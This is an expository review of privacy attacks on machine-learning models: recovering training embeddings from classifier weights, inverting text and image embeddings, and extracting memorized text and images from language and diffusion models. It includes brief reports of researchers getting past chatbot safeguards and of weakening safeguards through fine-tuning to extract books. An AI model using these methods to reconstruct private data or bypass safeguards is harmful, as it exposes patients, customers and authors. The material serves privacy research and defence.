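An attacker can also use an encoder to recover data that the encoder was never trained on. Suppose a clinic embeds 100 of its scans with DINO, trains a small classifier on the embeddings and publishes the classifier. An attacker could try to recover the scans from the classifier's parameters. Or suppose a company stores embeddings of its customers' messages instead of the messages, and someone steals the database. The thief could try to turn the embeddings back into text.

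### How a classifier's parameters store its training data

In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers like the clinic's. They embedded 100 photos with a frozen encoder, whose parameters stay fixed, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units to sort the embeddings into two classes. One task was to separate animals from plants and fungi, and the other was to separate five dishes from five others. All but one of the classifiers correctly classified more than 95% of new photos. The attacker needs the parameters of both the classifier and the encoder.

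Let $x_i$ be the embedding of photo *i*, $y_i$ its class (+1 or −1), and φ(*x*, θ) the output of a classifier with parameters θ. When a suitable network trains for long enough with the usual classification loss, its parameters approach a solution of

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta\, \phi(x_i, \theta), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \phi(x_i, \theta)$ describes how changing each parameter would change the output for photo *i*. The trained parameters are therefore a weighted sum of contributions from individual training photos.

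The hidden layer shows how direct the connection is. Each hidden unit outputs zero unless its input is positive. If unit *j* has incoming weights $w_j$ and outgoing weight $a_j$, its part of the equation is

$$w_j = a_j \sum_{i \,:\, \text{unit } j \text{ is active on } x_i} \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i$$

Each unit's incoming weights are a mixture of the training embeddings that activate it. With 500 units, the attacker gets up to 500 different mixtures of the same 100 embeddings.

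To separate them, the attacker starts with *m* random vectors $\hat{x}_j$ and random weights $\lambda_j$, then adjusts both to minimise

$$L = \Big\| \theta - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_j\, y_j\, \nabla_\theta\, \phi(\hat{x}_j, \theta) \Big\|^2$$

Oz and colleagues set *m* to 500 and assigned half the vectors to each class. They repeated the search 50 to 100 times with different settings, which gave 25,000 to 50,000 candidate embeddings for each classifier.

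Comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns helps explain when the attack works. The classifier has about 385,000 parameters, each of which gives one equation. The 100 embeddings have 768 numbers each, which makes 76,900 unknowns including their λ values. With a linear classifier on the same embeddings, which would have only 769 parameters, the attacker would get a single mixture of the embeddings. Oz and colleagues found that their attack works poorly on linear classifiers, which are common in practice. Adding training photos adds unknowns but no equations, yet the attack still recovered embeddings from training sets of up to 2,000 photos.

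### Why photos near the decision boundary are exposed

The equation comes from the theory of maximum-margin classifiers, which place the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Only those nearest examples limit where the boundary can go, and λ is zero for all the others. If the swan photo is far inside the animal class, removing it would not move the boundary, so the parameters may contain nothing about it. A photo of a fungus that looks like a sea creature would be much nearer the boundary and could contribute a lot to the parameters. In the experiments, the photos closest to the boundary had the most accurate reconstructions.

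The clinic's most exposed scans would therefore be the hardest to classify, and these may belong to patients with unusual conditions.

The theory describes very long training, but the attack works after much shorter training. For one classifier, the number of well-recovered embeddings began to rise after about 1,000 training steps and levelled off around step 2,000. Accuracy on new photos rose by at least another 1.5 percentage points between then and step 10,000. Stopping training early enough to prevent the attack would therefore make the classifier less accurate.

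The attack is also much less effective on classifiers trained without weight decay. But Jayaraman and colleagues found that stronger weight decay slightly reduced leakage from CLIP, so weight decay that helps protect an encoder's training data could make a classifier's training data easier to recover.

### From recovered embeddings to pictures

Oz and colleagues then search for an image whose embedding points in the same direction as the recovered one. They compare the two by cosine similarity, which ignores length, because the recovered vectors often have the wrong length. To produce the image, they adjust the parameters of an untrained image-generating network, whose structure favours natural-looking pictures, rather than changing pixels directly. An untrained network can't fill in details learned from other images, as Stable Diffusion can. One inversion takes about 30 minutes on a V100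 GPU.

DINO and a vision transformer trained with labels gave the best reconstructions. DINOv2 and older convolutional encoders were harder to invert. The method failed on CLIP, so Oz and colleagues used a diffusion model that generates images from CLIP embeddings. Its images look natural even when the recovered embedding is poor, but they may share only the class of the training photo. Oz and colleagues also had to rescale each CLIP vector to the length of the matching training embedding, a length that a real attacker would not know.

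They then inverted the true embeddings of the training photos to see how much detail the inversion step alone loses. Some reconstructions looked more like these inversions than like the photos, which suggests that the search for embeddings had worked well and that the inversion step lost much of the missing detail. A better inversion method could therefore reveal more from the same classifier.

The best reconstructions closely resemble training photos, but it is hard to say how many are near-copies. Oz and colleagues consider an embedding well recovered if its cosine similarity to the true embedding is above 0.75. They chose this threshold by comparing small CIFAR10 images pixel by pixel, and it may mean something different for DINO embeddings.

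### Choosing candidates without the training set

Inverting 25,000 candidates would take one GPU about 17 months. For their main results, Oz and colleagues compared the candidates with the real training embeddings and inverted the 40 best matches. The results are good evidence that the parameters contain the photos' embeddings, but an attacker could not select candidates this way without already having the training embeddings.

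Their alternative uses the fact that good candidates tend to cluster, probably because searches from different random starts arrive at the same true embedding while failed searches end up in different places. They grouped 25,000 candidates from the DINO-based food classifier into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity. They then averaged the candidates in each of the 45 largest clusters and inverted the averages, which takes less than a day on one GPU.

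Judged by eye, the resulting pictures resembled training photos from the same clusters. This is the only test of the full attack without the training set. On a CIFAR10 classifier, where the attack recovers pixels directly without inversion, clustering also found many good reconstructions, and the exact number of clusters mattered little.

### Recovering a text from its embedding

Someone who steals a database of vectors already has the embeddings and only needs to invert them. According to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026), Song and Raghunathan's 2020 attack recovered 50% to 70% of a sentence's words. In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, a four-step method that can recover whole passages word for word.

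1. One network turns the stolen vector into a rough guess at the text.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same encoder.
3. A second network, the corrector, receives the guess, its vector, the stolen vector and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a better guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, keeping several guesses at a time for the best results.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) lists the original results and reproduces many of them. For GTR-base, a public encoder, the first guess never exactly matched a text of 32 tokens (words or parts of words). After 50 corrections, 40.6% of guesses matched exactly, and keeping several guesses at a time raised this to 92.0%. The reproduction reached 94.0%.

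The first three rows of the next table are the original 2023 results. The other rows come from Elaasar and Lopes, who used at most five corrections and one guess at a time. The ranges in those rows cover five kinds of text, including computer code and health questions.

| Encoder | Text length | Exactly recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92.0 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 32 tokens | 60.9 |
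| OpenAI ada-002 | 81 tokens | 8.0 |
| GTR-base | 60–80 characters | 6.0–14.8 |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 60–80 characters | 7.0–31.6 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 60–80 characters | 9.8–47.4 |

Exact recovery rates fall quickly as texts get longer, but a single wrong word makes a reconstruction count as a failure. At 81 tokens, the reconstructions still had a token F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 84 out of 100, so most of a private message could leak without an exact match.

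The vector has more than enough room for an 81-token text. With a vocabulary of 32,000, such a text carries at most about 1,200 bits, while the vector's 1,536 numbers, at 16 bits each, hold almost 25,000. The limit therefore seems to lie in the attack. The attack network's training also matters. A network trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts exactly, compared with 60.9% for one trained for 32-token texts.

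Elaasar and Lopes's results are far below 92% for GTR-base as well as for newer encoders, so their shorter search and different texts probably explain much of the gap. The lower figures therefore don't show that newer encoders are safer.

### Guessing from familiar wording

The attack networks can predict likely wording, so a correct reconstruction may be partly a guess. The 47.4% in the table is for health-related prompts, many of which probably start with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes did not test their networks without the real vector. When they paraphrased a set of general instructions, exact recovery from the OpenAI encoder fell from 24.5% to 19.8%, possibly because the new wording was less predictable.

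Passwords are a better test because many of them follow no ordinary language pattern. Seputis and Langerak used ada-002 to embed 1,000 leaked passwords at each of three strengths. Without being tuned for passwords, the attack exactly recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The network could hardly have produced the hard ones it recovered from general knowledge, so their characters must have come from the vectors.

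### Attacks with fewer queries or no paired data

vec2text needs new networks for every encoder. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, put the training data at 5 million texts with their embeddings, each of which costs a query. Their own method, ZSinvert, uses an existing language model to propose next words and keeps the partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the stolen vector. It then asks for sentences similar to the best result and searches again. A correction network, trained once on another encoder's output, tidies the text.

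On 32-token passages, ZSinvert reached token F1 scores between 50 and 60 for four encoders, well below the 99 that vec2text reached on GTR-base. Zhang and colleagues report a leakage rate above 80% on emails from the energy company Enron. However, they measured it by asking GPT-4 whether the reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original, so a reconstruction that got only the topic right could count as a leak. One reconstruction of a congratulatory email did include the promotion and the recipient's new rank.

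ZSinvert uses fewer queries than vec2text only when the attacker has few vectors to invert. It keeps 30 partial texts and tries 30 next tokens for each, so it embeds up to 900 candidates per token. For a 32-token text and nine rounds of search, that comes to about 260,000 queries. After about 20 texts, the attacker would have used more queries than vec2text needs for training. Once trained, vec2text could invert thousands more texts with far fewer queries for each.

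Other attacks work without query access. *Embedding Inference Attack* describes TEIA, a 2024 method that trains a substitute encoder on a small set of leaked texts and their vectors. On one set of OpenAI embeddings, it scored 0.22 out of 1 for overlap with the original wording, compared with 0.14 for an older attack.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) also removes the need for leaked pairs. Its method, vec2vec, uses the overall arrangement of the vectors to learn to translate them from an unknown encoder's space into a known one's. An attacker can then run an inversion attack built for the known encoder. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the translation network with a linear map. Any translation error adds to the inversion error, so the exact-recovery rates for vec2text don't apply to translated vectors.

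### Adding noise or rounding the vectors

Small changes to stored vectors, such as rounding or adding random noise, can disrupt vec2text without affecting search. When Seputis and Langerak rounded each number to 8 bits, search quality on one dataset stayed the same, while the similarity between reconstructed and original texts fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on a 100-point scale.

But the attack networks had been trained on unaltered vectors. A rounded vector of 768 numbers still holds 6,144 bits, so an attacker who trained on rounded vectors might regain much of the lost accuracy. Researchers have already tested stronger attacks against noise. ZSinvert remains effective at noise levels up to 0.01, the setting that Seputis and Langerak found best against vec2text. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) removes noise from the vectors before inverting them. A company should therefore protect stored embeddings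 as carefully as the original texts.

### What a stored image vector reveals

An image embedding can reveal what a photo shows even if the attacker can't reconstruct the photo. In *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) translate a stolen embedding into the space of an encoder they control and retrieve matching tags, such as "brown dog" or "man rides horse". A language model then turns the tags into a caption. They tested the attack on embeddings from Gemini, Cohere, Nomic and CLIP.

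The translation requires the original pictures for some of the stolen vectors. The attacker fits a matrix *W* that maps these vectors to the attacker's own embeddings of the same pictures, much as *LeakyCLIP* maps caption embeddings to image embeddings.

With 10,000 such images, the captions scored close to 50 out of 100 for shared wording with captions that a language model wrote from the photos' true tags. The attack rarely found the exact tags, scoring below 0.25 out of 1, but often found related ones.

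Chen and colleagues also report a score above 20 with a single known image and conclude that one leaked example is enough to make embeddings vulnerable. This conclusion doesn't follow. If the known image has stolen vector *v* and attacker's embedding *a*, any other stolen vector *v*′ becomes

$$v'W = \frac{v' \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, a$$

This is always a multiple of *a*. Cosine similarity ignores length, so every photo in the database gets the same tags as long as the multiple is positive. A generic caption therefore scores about 20, and the evidence of leakage is the increase above that score as the number of known images grows.

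Chen and colleagues then used a diffusion model to generate rough pictures from the translated vectors. In these pictures, vision-language models identified nearly half the objects they had found in the original photos. That is a substantial leak if the photos show a medical device or the inside of a home, but like the retrieval attacks on CLIP, it reveals attributes of the photos rather than producing near-copies.

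### Identity in CLIP and DINO embeddings

For their test of whether two photos show the same person, George and colleagues trained the classifiers on some people and tested them on others. The table gives the percentage of true matches found when the classifiers were trained on 16 photos per person. It also includes ArcFace, an encoder built for face recognition, for comparison.

| Encoder | CelebA photos | VGGFace2 photos |
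|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| DINOv3 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| CLIP | 19.8 | 14.1 |
| ArcFace | 94.0 | 79.6 |

The CelebA test had only about 6,400 pairs of different people and the VGGFace2 test about 16,000, too few to precisely measure the target rate of one false match in 10,000. One or two errors could shift the results, so the difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3 means little. The gap between ArcFace and the others is far too large to be explained by the small number of pairs.

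Both datasets contain photos of celebrities, and CLIP's training data may have paired photos of these people with their names. This might explain part of CLIP's lead over the DINO models. Repeating the test with people who aren't famous would help check this. Webster and Furon extracted far more identity information from CLIP, but they combined many photos of each person and used the text encoder to search for names.

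George and colleagues also tried to generate faces from single vectors with four different attacks. An attack succeeded if a separate face-recognition model matched the generated face to the real person. The success rate was 67% to 100% for ArcFace, but near zero or in the low single digits for CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. They conclude that these last three encoders are robust to inversion. They also note that the result depends on the image generator and the amount of computing used, and doesn't prove privacy. The result applies only to identity, so a picture with the wrong face could still show the right clothes or room.

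### Reconstruction from patch vectors

A system that shares all of an encoder's patch vectors exposes much more. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies services that run part of a model on a user's phone and send that part's output to a server. After the last layer of a small CLIP model, the output is 197 vectors of 768 numbers each, slightly more numbers than the image has.

Lei and colleagues used white-box access, with Stable Diffusion to keep the pictures realistic. They reached a structural similarity of 0.67 for CLIP and 0.76 for DINOv2, where 1 means identical, but tested only 30 images. The CLIP result fell to 0.40 with a diffusion model trained only on bedrooms, so the choice of generator matters greatly. A decoder without a diffusion model still scored 0.74, though its pictures were less sharp, so the patch vectors themselves must contain much of the layout.

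Small text is harder to recover. Zhou, Wu and Jiang (2026), in *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, tried to read five-character codes from the image vectors inside vision-language models. They recovered none of the 48 codes from any of three models with a vision encoder, though they could usually find where the code was. They recovered 42 and 46 of the 48 from two models that feed image patches almost directly into the language model.

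Zhou and colleagues conclude that a vision encoder acts as a privacy boundary. Their result shows that encoders make exact text much harder to read, but they trained their decoders on only 192 pages for this test, so a better-trained decoder might still succeed.

### Why these attacks don't show that the encoder memorized anything

In the classifier attack, the encoder's parameters were fixed before the classifier was trained on any photos. The classifier stored the photos' embeddings, and the attack used the encoder only to turn them back into pictures. If the clinic retrained the classifier on a new set of scans, the attack would recover those scans with the same encoder.

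In embedding inversion, the information about a message comes from its stolen vector, so even perfect recovery of the message would not be evidence that the encoder was trained on it.

Inversion could help test for memorization if it worked better on training examples than on similar new ones. A researcher would need to invert both sets with the same attack, then repeat the comparison on an encoder trained on neither. Even a clear difference would reveal only whether an example was in the training data, because the attacker must already have the vector of the complete text or photo.

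### Extracting the training texts of text encoders

The most direct attempts to extract training texts from an encoder used BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words. An attacker can use it to generate text, though slowly, by starting with any sequence, hiding one word at a time and replacing it with a word the model predicts.

*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021) applies this method to a BERT model trained on hospital notes from the MIMIC-III dataset, with 46,520 patient names. The researchers generated text and ranked it by how much likelier it was under the clinical model than under an ordinary BERT. They then checked how many of the 100 highest-ranked names belonged to patients named in the notes. Ordinary BERT serves as a reference model because it can also produce common names.

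The study also looked for links between patients and their conditions. According to the study, it is unclear how far these results reflect memorized facts about individuals, since a model could also have learned which conditions are common among patients. For example, a model could correctly link a patient to high blood pressure without having memorized that patient's notes.

*Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) tests five clinical BERT models trained on the same dataset. The models differ in size and training time, and one was trained with the patient's substitute name at the start of every sentence to measure how names affect memorization. Membership inference starts from a complete note, so it can't recover an unknown diagnosis.

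These results apply only indirectly to the embedding models used in modern search systems. Those models usually output a vector and have no layer for predicting words, so an attacker can't make them generate text in the same way. There is little evidence on whether they leak their training texts, since the inversion studies don't address that question.

The caption test for CLIP suggests one way to fill this gap. Many text encoders learn from pairs, such as a question and the passage that answers it. A researcher could embed a training question, retrieve the nearest public passages and check whether they contain facts from the hidden answer more often than passages retrieved by an encoder that never trained on the pair.

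## Comparison with extraction from language and diffusion models

Language models output text and diffusion models output images, so an attacker can read training data directly from the output instead of interpreting a vector. Researchers have recovered exact paragraphs, near-identical photographs and a few almost complete books this way. The closest equivalents for encoders are about 50 CLIP reconstructions that may be near-copies of training images.

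### How extraction from a generator works

The attacker gets the model to produce output, then checks whether that output is in the training data. An attacker who knows the start of a training document, called the prefix, can prompt the model to continue it. Without any knowledge of the training data, an attacker can sample many outputs from arbitrary prompts and search them for matches.

Each approach has its own definition of memorization. Let Gen(*p*) be the model's output for a prompt *p*, and let *x* be a piece of training text that follows the prefix *p* in the training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call *x* discoverably memorized if

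$$\text{Gen}(p) = x$$

A training example *x* is extractably memorized if an attacker without access to the training data can construct any prompt that makes the model output *x*. Measuring discoverable memorization requires the true prefixes, which a developer has but an outsider usually lacks. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes discoverable memorization as a loose upper bound on what a model has memorized, and the results of extraction attacks as a loose lower bound.

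The usual test for discoverable memorization takes 100 tokens of training text, prompts the model with the first 50 (about 38 words), and counts a success if the model's output matches the remaining 50. Most studies require an exact match, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

Testers often make only one attempt, in which the model always picks the likeliest next token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) argues that this underestimates the risk, because real systems choose tokens partly at random and an attacker can try again. If the model produces the right continuation with probability *q* on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* attempts is

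$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If *q* is 0.1%, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of success. Testers who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate *q* directly by multiplying the probabilities of the 50 tokens, without making any attempts.

### Early results

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) introduced the sampling attack on GPT-2. The researchers checked candidates by hand with web searches and confirmed about 600 memorized sequences, roughly 0.00001% of the training data. In later tests, many language models could complete about 1% of their training data when given true prefixes from it.

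Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that most of this gap came from the difficulty of checking outputs. They ran the GPT-2 attack on nine models with public training data, generated a billion tokens from each, and automatically searched the training data for matches. Each model produced about 365,000 to 2.9 million different 50-token strings from its training set. They also extracted over 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for $200 in query fees, using nine terabytes of public web text to check the outputs.

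For images, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so the attack looked for captions that produced at least ten nearly identical ones. Of the pictures, 94 matched a training image by pixel distance, and inspection by eye brought the total to 109. The same method recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images from Imagen, a larger Google model.

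### Whole books

Averages can hide very strong memorization of particular works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta used to train its Llama models. About every ten characters in each book, they computed the probability that a model would correctly continue a 50-token prefix. They counted a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

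Llama 3.1 70B could continue only about 0.6% of random sequences from Books3. Extractable passages made up less than 2% of most of the 200 books tested, but about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book. Even when the minimum probability for extraction was raised to 50%, they made up 43% of that book. Extractable passages made up less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel.

The researchers then generated nearly all of *Harry Potter*, starting from its first few words. Their code fed the model's output back to it and supplied the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped. The result scored 0.992 on a measure of matching text where 1 is identical.

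Prefix length greatly affects extraction from books the model has memorized less well. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, extractable passages covered about 12.5% of the text with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Discoverable memorization is therefore an upper bound only in a loose sense, since a longer prefix can reveal much more.

Commercial chatbots' safeguards against extraction do not always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four systems in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards in the Claude and GPT models, but a plain request was enough for the other two.

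These figures come from the best single run on each system, and settings differed between systems, so they can't be used to rank the systems by risk. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. All four models now have successors, for which the study gives no results.

### Memorized but out of reach

A model can memorize text that no attacker could realistically extract. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with newer books by the same authors. They counted a training passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than every passage of the newer book, other than quotations from older works.

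By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker making 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book word for word. Recovering a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers therefore propose that extractable memorization should require both evidence of memorization and near-certain recovery within a realistic number of attempts.

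For some passages, a search that follows several likely continuations at once can succeed far sooner than random sampling, so the 12.3% figure applies only to one way of generating text.

Attackers have also become better at extracting training text from models without knowing any of it beforehand. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) optimised prompts and reached a verbatim extraction rate of 22.2% over 500 prompts for Llama 2 70B. For two chat versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, which they first fine-tuned to weaken the safeguards, the rates were 18.8% and 10.6%, compared with 2.8% and 1.0% for an earlier fine-tuning attack.

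Their attack requires the model's parameters, and the rate doesn't measure how sensitive the text is. One memorized passage they show, from an earlier type of attack, is the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd".

### A language model trained with differential privacy

Google's Gemma models have memorized less with each generation, but every ordinary version has memorized a detectable amount of its training data. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter version that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy. When prompted with 50-token prefixes from about a million training samples, the model produced no matching continuations, even allowing for differences of up to 10%.

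Finding no matches in a million samples is still consistent with a true rate of about three in a million. In a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, that rate could mean roughly 400,000 memorized pieces of 100 tokens. The formal guarantee makes such memorization much less likely for text that appears only once. With ε at 2, training on a sequence can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 7.4, apart from the tiny allowance δ.

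The guarantee is weaker for repeated text. It applies to a single 1,024-token sequence and counts each copy separately, but the training mixture could include a document up to seven times. Under the standard rule, ε grows in proportion to the number of copies, so seven copies would give an ε of 14, which allows a factor of about 1.2 million.

Private training also made VaultGemma less capable. It scored 11.2% on a trivia benchmark, while the similarly sized Gemma 3 scored 39.8%. Its developers say it is about as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier.

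### Images that remain after pruning

Some developers try to remove memorized images from a trained diffusion model by pruning, or deleting the weights that seem responsible. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding DoRI*, tested two pruning methods, NeMo and Wanda, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They first used the original captions, then searched for other inputs to the image generator that would reproduce the images. The table gives the percentage of memorized images that the model reproduced in at least one of ten attempts.

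| Version of the model | Original captions | Optimised inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 98 | – |
| Pruned with NeMo | 20 | 99 |
| Pruned with Wanda | 0 | 72 |
| Fine-tuned to remove the images | – | 2 |

Pruning mostly broke the link between the caption and the image without removing the image. Fine-tuning the whole model against many different inputs worked much better and did not reduce the quality of the model's other images.

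The search for new inputs uses the memorized image itself, so it can test whether the model retains a known image but can't discover an unknown one. A long enough search could also make the model generate almost any picture, so the 72% and 99% would be weak evidence without a comparison to images the model had not memorized. Kowalczuk and colleagues limited the search to 50 steps, which reproduced at most 2% of those images. Reliably reproducing them took more than 500 steps.

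### What the attacker holds and what comes out

The table compares attacks on generators with the main attacks on encoders.

| | Language and diffusion models | Encoders |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Query access is often enough; targeted attacks add a prefix or caption | A background crop, caption or photos of a person, and usually public images or a list of names |
| What comes out | Verbatim text or nearly identical pixels | A label, a list of objects, a similar public image or a name; occasionally a rough picture |
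| How testers verify it | By matching it to the training data or a large public collection | By comparing the model with one that did not train on the example |
| Share of data affected | About 1% of training text in many prefix tests, but nearly all of a few books | At least 10% of the photos tested for one VICReg model; far less on average for large CLIP models |

Text extracted from a language model can be easier to verify than an answer extracted from an encoder. A long passage can be recognizable as a real document, and a web search may confirm it. An attacker who gets "black swan" from an encoder has only a confidence score to suggest that the answer is right. But the most sensitive text may not be online, so an attacker cannot always confirm what a language model produces either.

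When the training data is secret, testers rely on the length of a match. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues compared training data with news articles written later and found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations. They doubled this to set a minimum match length of 50 tokens. Ahmed and colleagues counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, since they could not check the companies' training data.

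Match length is less reliable for repetitive data. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026), which studies DNA models, also considers how many places in the data a sequence matches and how complex the sequence is. A long match to a simple repeated pattern would reveal little about any one person's genome.

A similar problem arose when Nasr, Hayes and colleagues trained small diffusion models on CIFAR-10. A strict limit on pixel distance mostly selected blue skies and green landscapes, which resemble many training images. They switched to measuring whether an output was unusually close to one training image compared with the next-closest ones. This is a near-copy test in the sense used for encoders.

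### A prefix and a background crop

The déjà vu test resembles the standard test for language models. In both, the tester has part of a training example and tries to recover the rest. Training also links the two parts in both cases, since a language model learns to predict each next token and VICReg learns to match different crops of the same photo.

The answers differ enormously in how specific they are. Choosing one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits of information. In the newer books that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used for comparison, Llama 3.1 70B gave even the most predictable 50-token passage a probability of no more than about 10⁻²¹, and

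$$-\log_2 10^{-21} \approx 70 \text{ bits}$$

A language model that had never seen a passage like this would almost never get all 50 tokens right by luck, so many studies of language models have no correlation baseline. The baseline is central to research on encoders because an encoder that had never seen the swan photo could easily get "black swan" right, since water often appears with waterbirds.

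Tests with short continuations also need a baseline. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set and 5,000 newer ones. The table shows the percentage of training continuations that the model got exactly right on its single most likely attempt, and the false-positive rate calculated from the newer passages.

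| Length of continuation | Training passages completed (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54 | 1.84 |
| 50 tokens | 0.74 | 0.04 |

Predictability alone would therefore produce nearly a quarter of the apparent rate for 10 tokens. For 50 tokens, the share is about 5%, which is too high because it comes from a single "newer" passage that turned out to contain text from the training data.

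Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues define a calibrated memorization rate as the share of training passages whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, minus the same share for unseen passages. The déjà vu score of Meehan and colleagues has the same form, but it compares two models on the same photo instead of comparing two sets of text on the same model. Comparing texts avoids training a second model, but the unseen text must be as predictable as the training text. The déjà vu score has no such requirement, but its two models must be equally good.

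A prefix is much easier to obtain than the exact pixels of a background crop. An attacker may know the first line of a book or the standard opening of a contract.

An attacker can also use a language model's output as the next prefix, which is how a few words led to almost all of *Harry Potter*. The déjà vu attack can't continue this way, because a correct label or a public photo of a different swan doesn't give the attacker any more pixels of the training photo.

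Inpainting is a closer match to the crop test. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues hid parts of training images and new images, then used a diffusion model to fill them in. The output is pixels, so a tester can compare it with the hidden region and measure detail that a class label leaves out. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) applies a similar idea to text. It targets language models that can fill a gap using the words on both sides, so the part of the example the attacker already has does not need to be the beginning.

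### Why the rates have no common scale

Extraction studies report percentages of very different things.

| Test | Reported rate (%) | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.03 | The 350,000 most duplicated training images |
| Small diffusion models | 2.5 | All CIFAR-10 training images, with results from 16 models combined |
| RedPajama 7B | 1.4 | Tokens in the model's output |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.6 | Random 100-token sequences from Books3 |
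| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 50.7 | 1,000 sequences from an extraction benchmark |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 | Words in one book |
| VICReg | At least 10 | Training photos with a usable background |
| CLIP ViT-B-16 | 4.3 | Reconstructions from 5,000 captions |

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) obtained the GPT-Neo figure in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* by generating 20 possible continuations for each prefix and picking the most likely one. Many models complete only about 1% of their training text, so the benchmark's sequences must be much easier to extract than average. The figure therefore doesn't show that GPT-Neo had memorized half its training data.

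The memorized share of a model's output is also hard to interpret, since a model could keep repeating the same memorized passage. In a billion tokens of output, Pythia 1.4B produced memorized text about twice as often as GPT-Neo 6B (0.45% against 0.22%). But with far more sampling, GPT-Neo produced more distinct memorized strings. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on how much output the tester samples.

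The attacks differ in how they define success as well as in their denominators. An exact continuation fails if one word in 50 is wrong, while any photo of a black swan can help the déjà vu test succeed. VICReg's 10% and Llama's 0.6% therefore don't show which model retained more of its training data.

A fairer comparison would give both models questions of similar difficulty. A tester could have a language model choose the topic of a hidden continuation from a list of 1,000, then subtract from its accuracy the accuracy of a model not trained on the document. The result would be much closer to a déjà vu score, though it would still depend on how predictable the topics were from the prefixes.

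Membership inference rates can't replace extraction rates either. Al Sahili and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the training sequences most vulnerable to membership inference were not necessarily the easiest to extract. In encoders, SSLMem scores likewise did not predict déjà vu results.

### Duplication, model size and repeated training

Earlier research summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that language models consistently memorize more as they get larger and as text repeats more often in their training data. Larger encoders also tend to memorize more. The size trend does not hold for every example of either kind of model. Passages that Pythia 12B could reproduce at least half the time made up 0.26% of *Sandman Slim*, compared with 0.12% for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, though both figures are tiny.

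Most of the images Stable Diffusion memorized had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. This exaggerates the importance of duplication, because Nasr, Hayes and colleagues searched among the most duplicated images. They also tested images unlike anything else in the data. Imagen reproduced 3 of its 500 most unusual training images, each of which appeared only once, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Unusual images also get the highest memorization scores in encoders.

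A single exact copy in the training set can be enough to make a sequence extractable from a language model. Every sequence in the GPT-Neo benchmark appears only once in the training set, and the model completed half of them. Some may have had near-duplicates, which Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argue should count as repeated exposure.

Little comparable evidence exists for encoders trained on each image only a few times. VICReg's high déjà vu score came after 1,000 passes through its training set, and the CLIP models in the caption test were trained for 200. This repetition is closer to that of the small CIFAR-10 diffusion models than to that of a language model trained on most documents once or twice.

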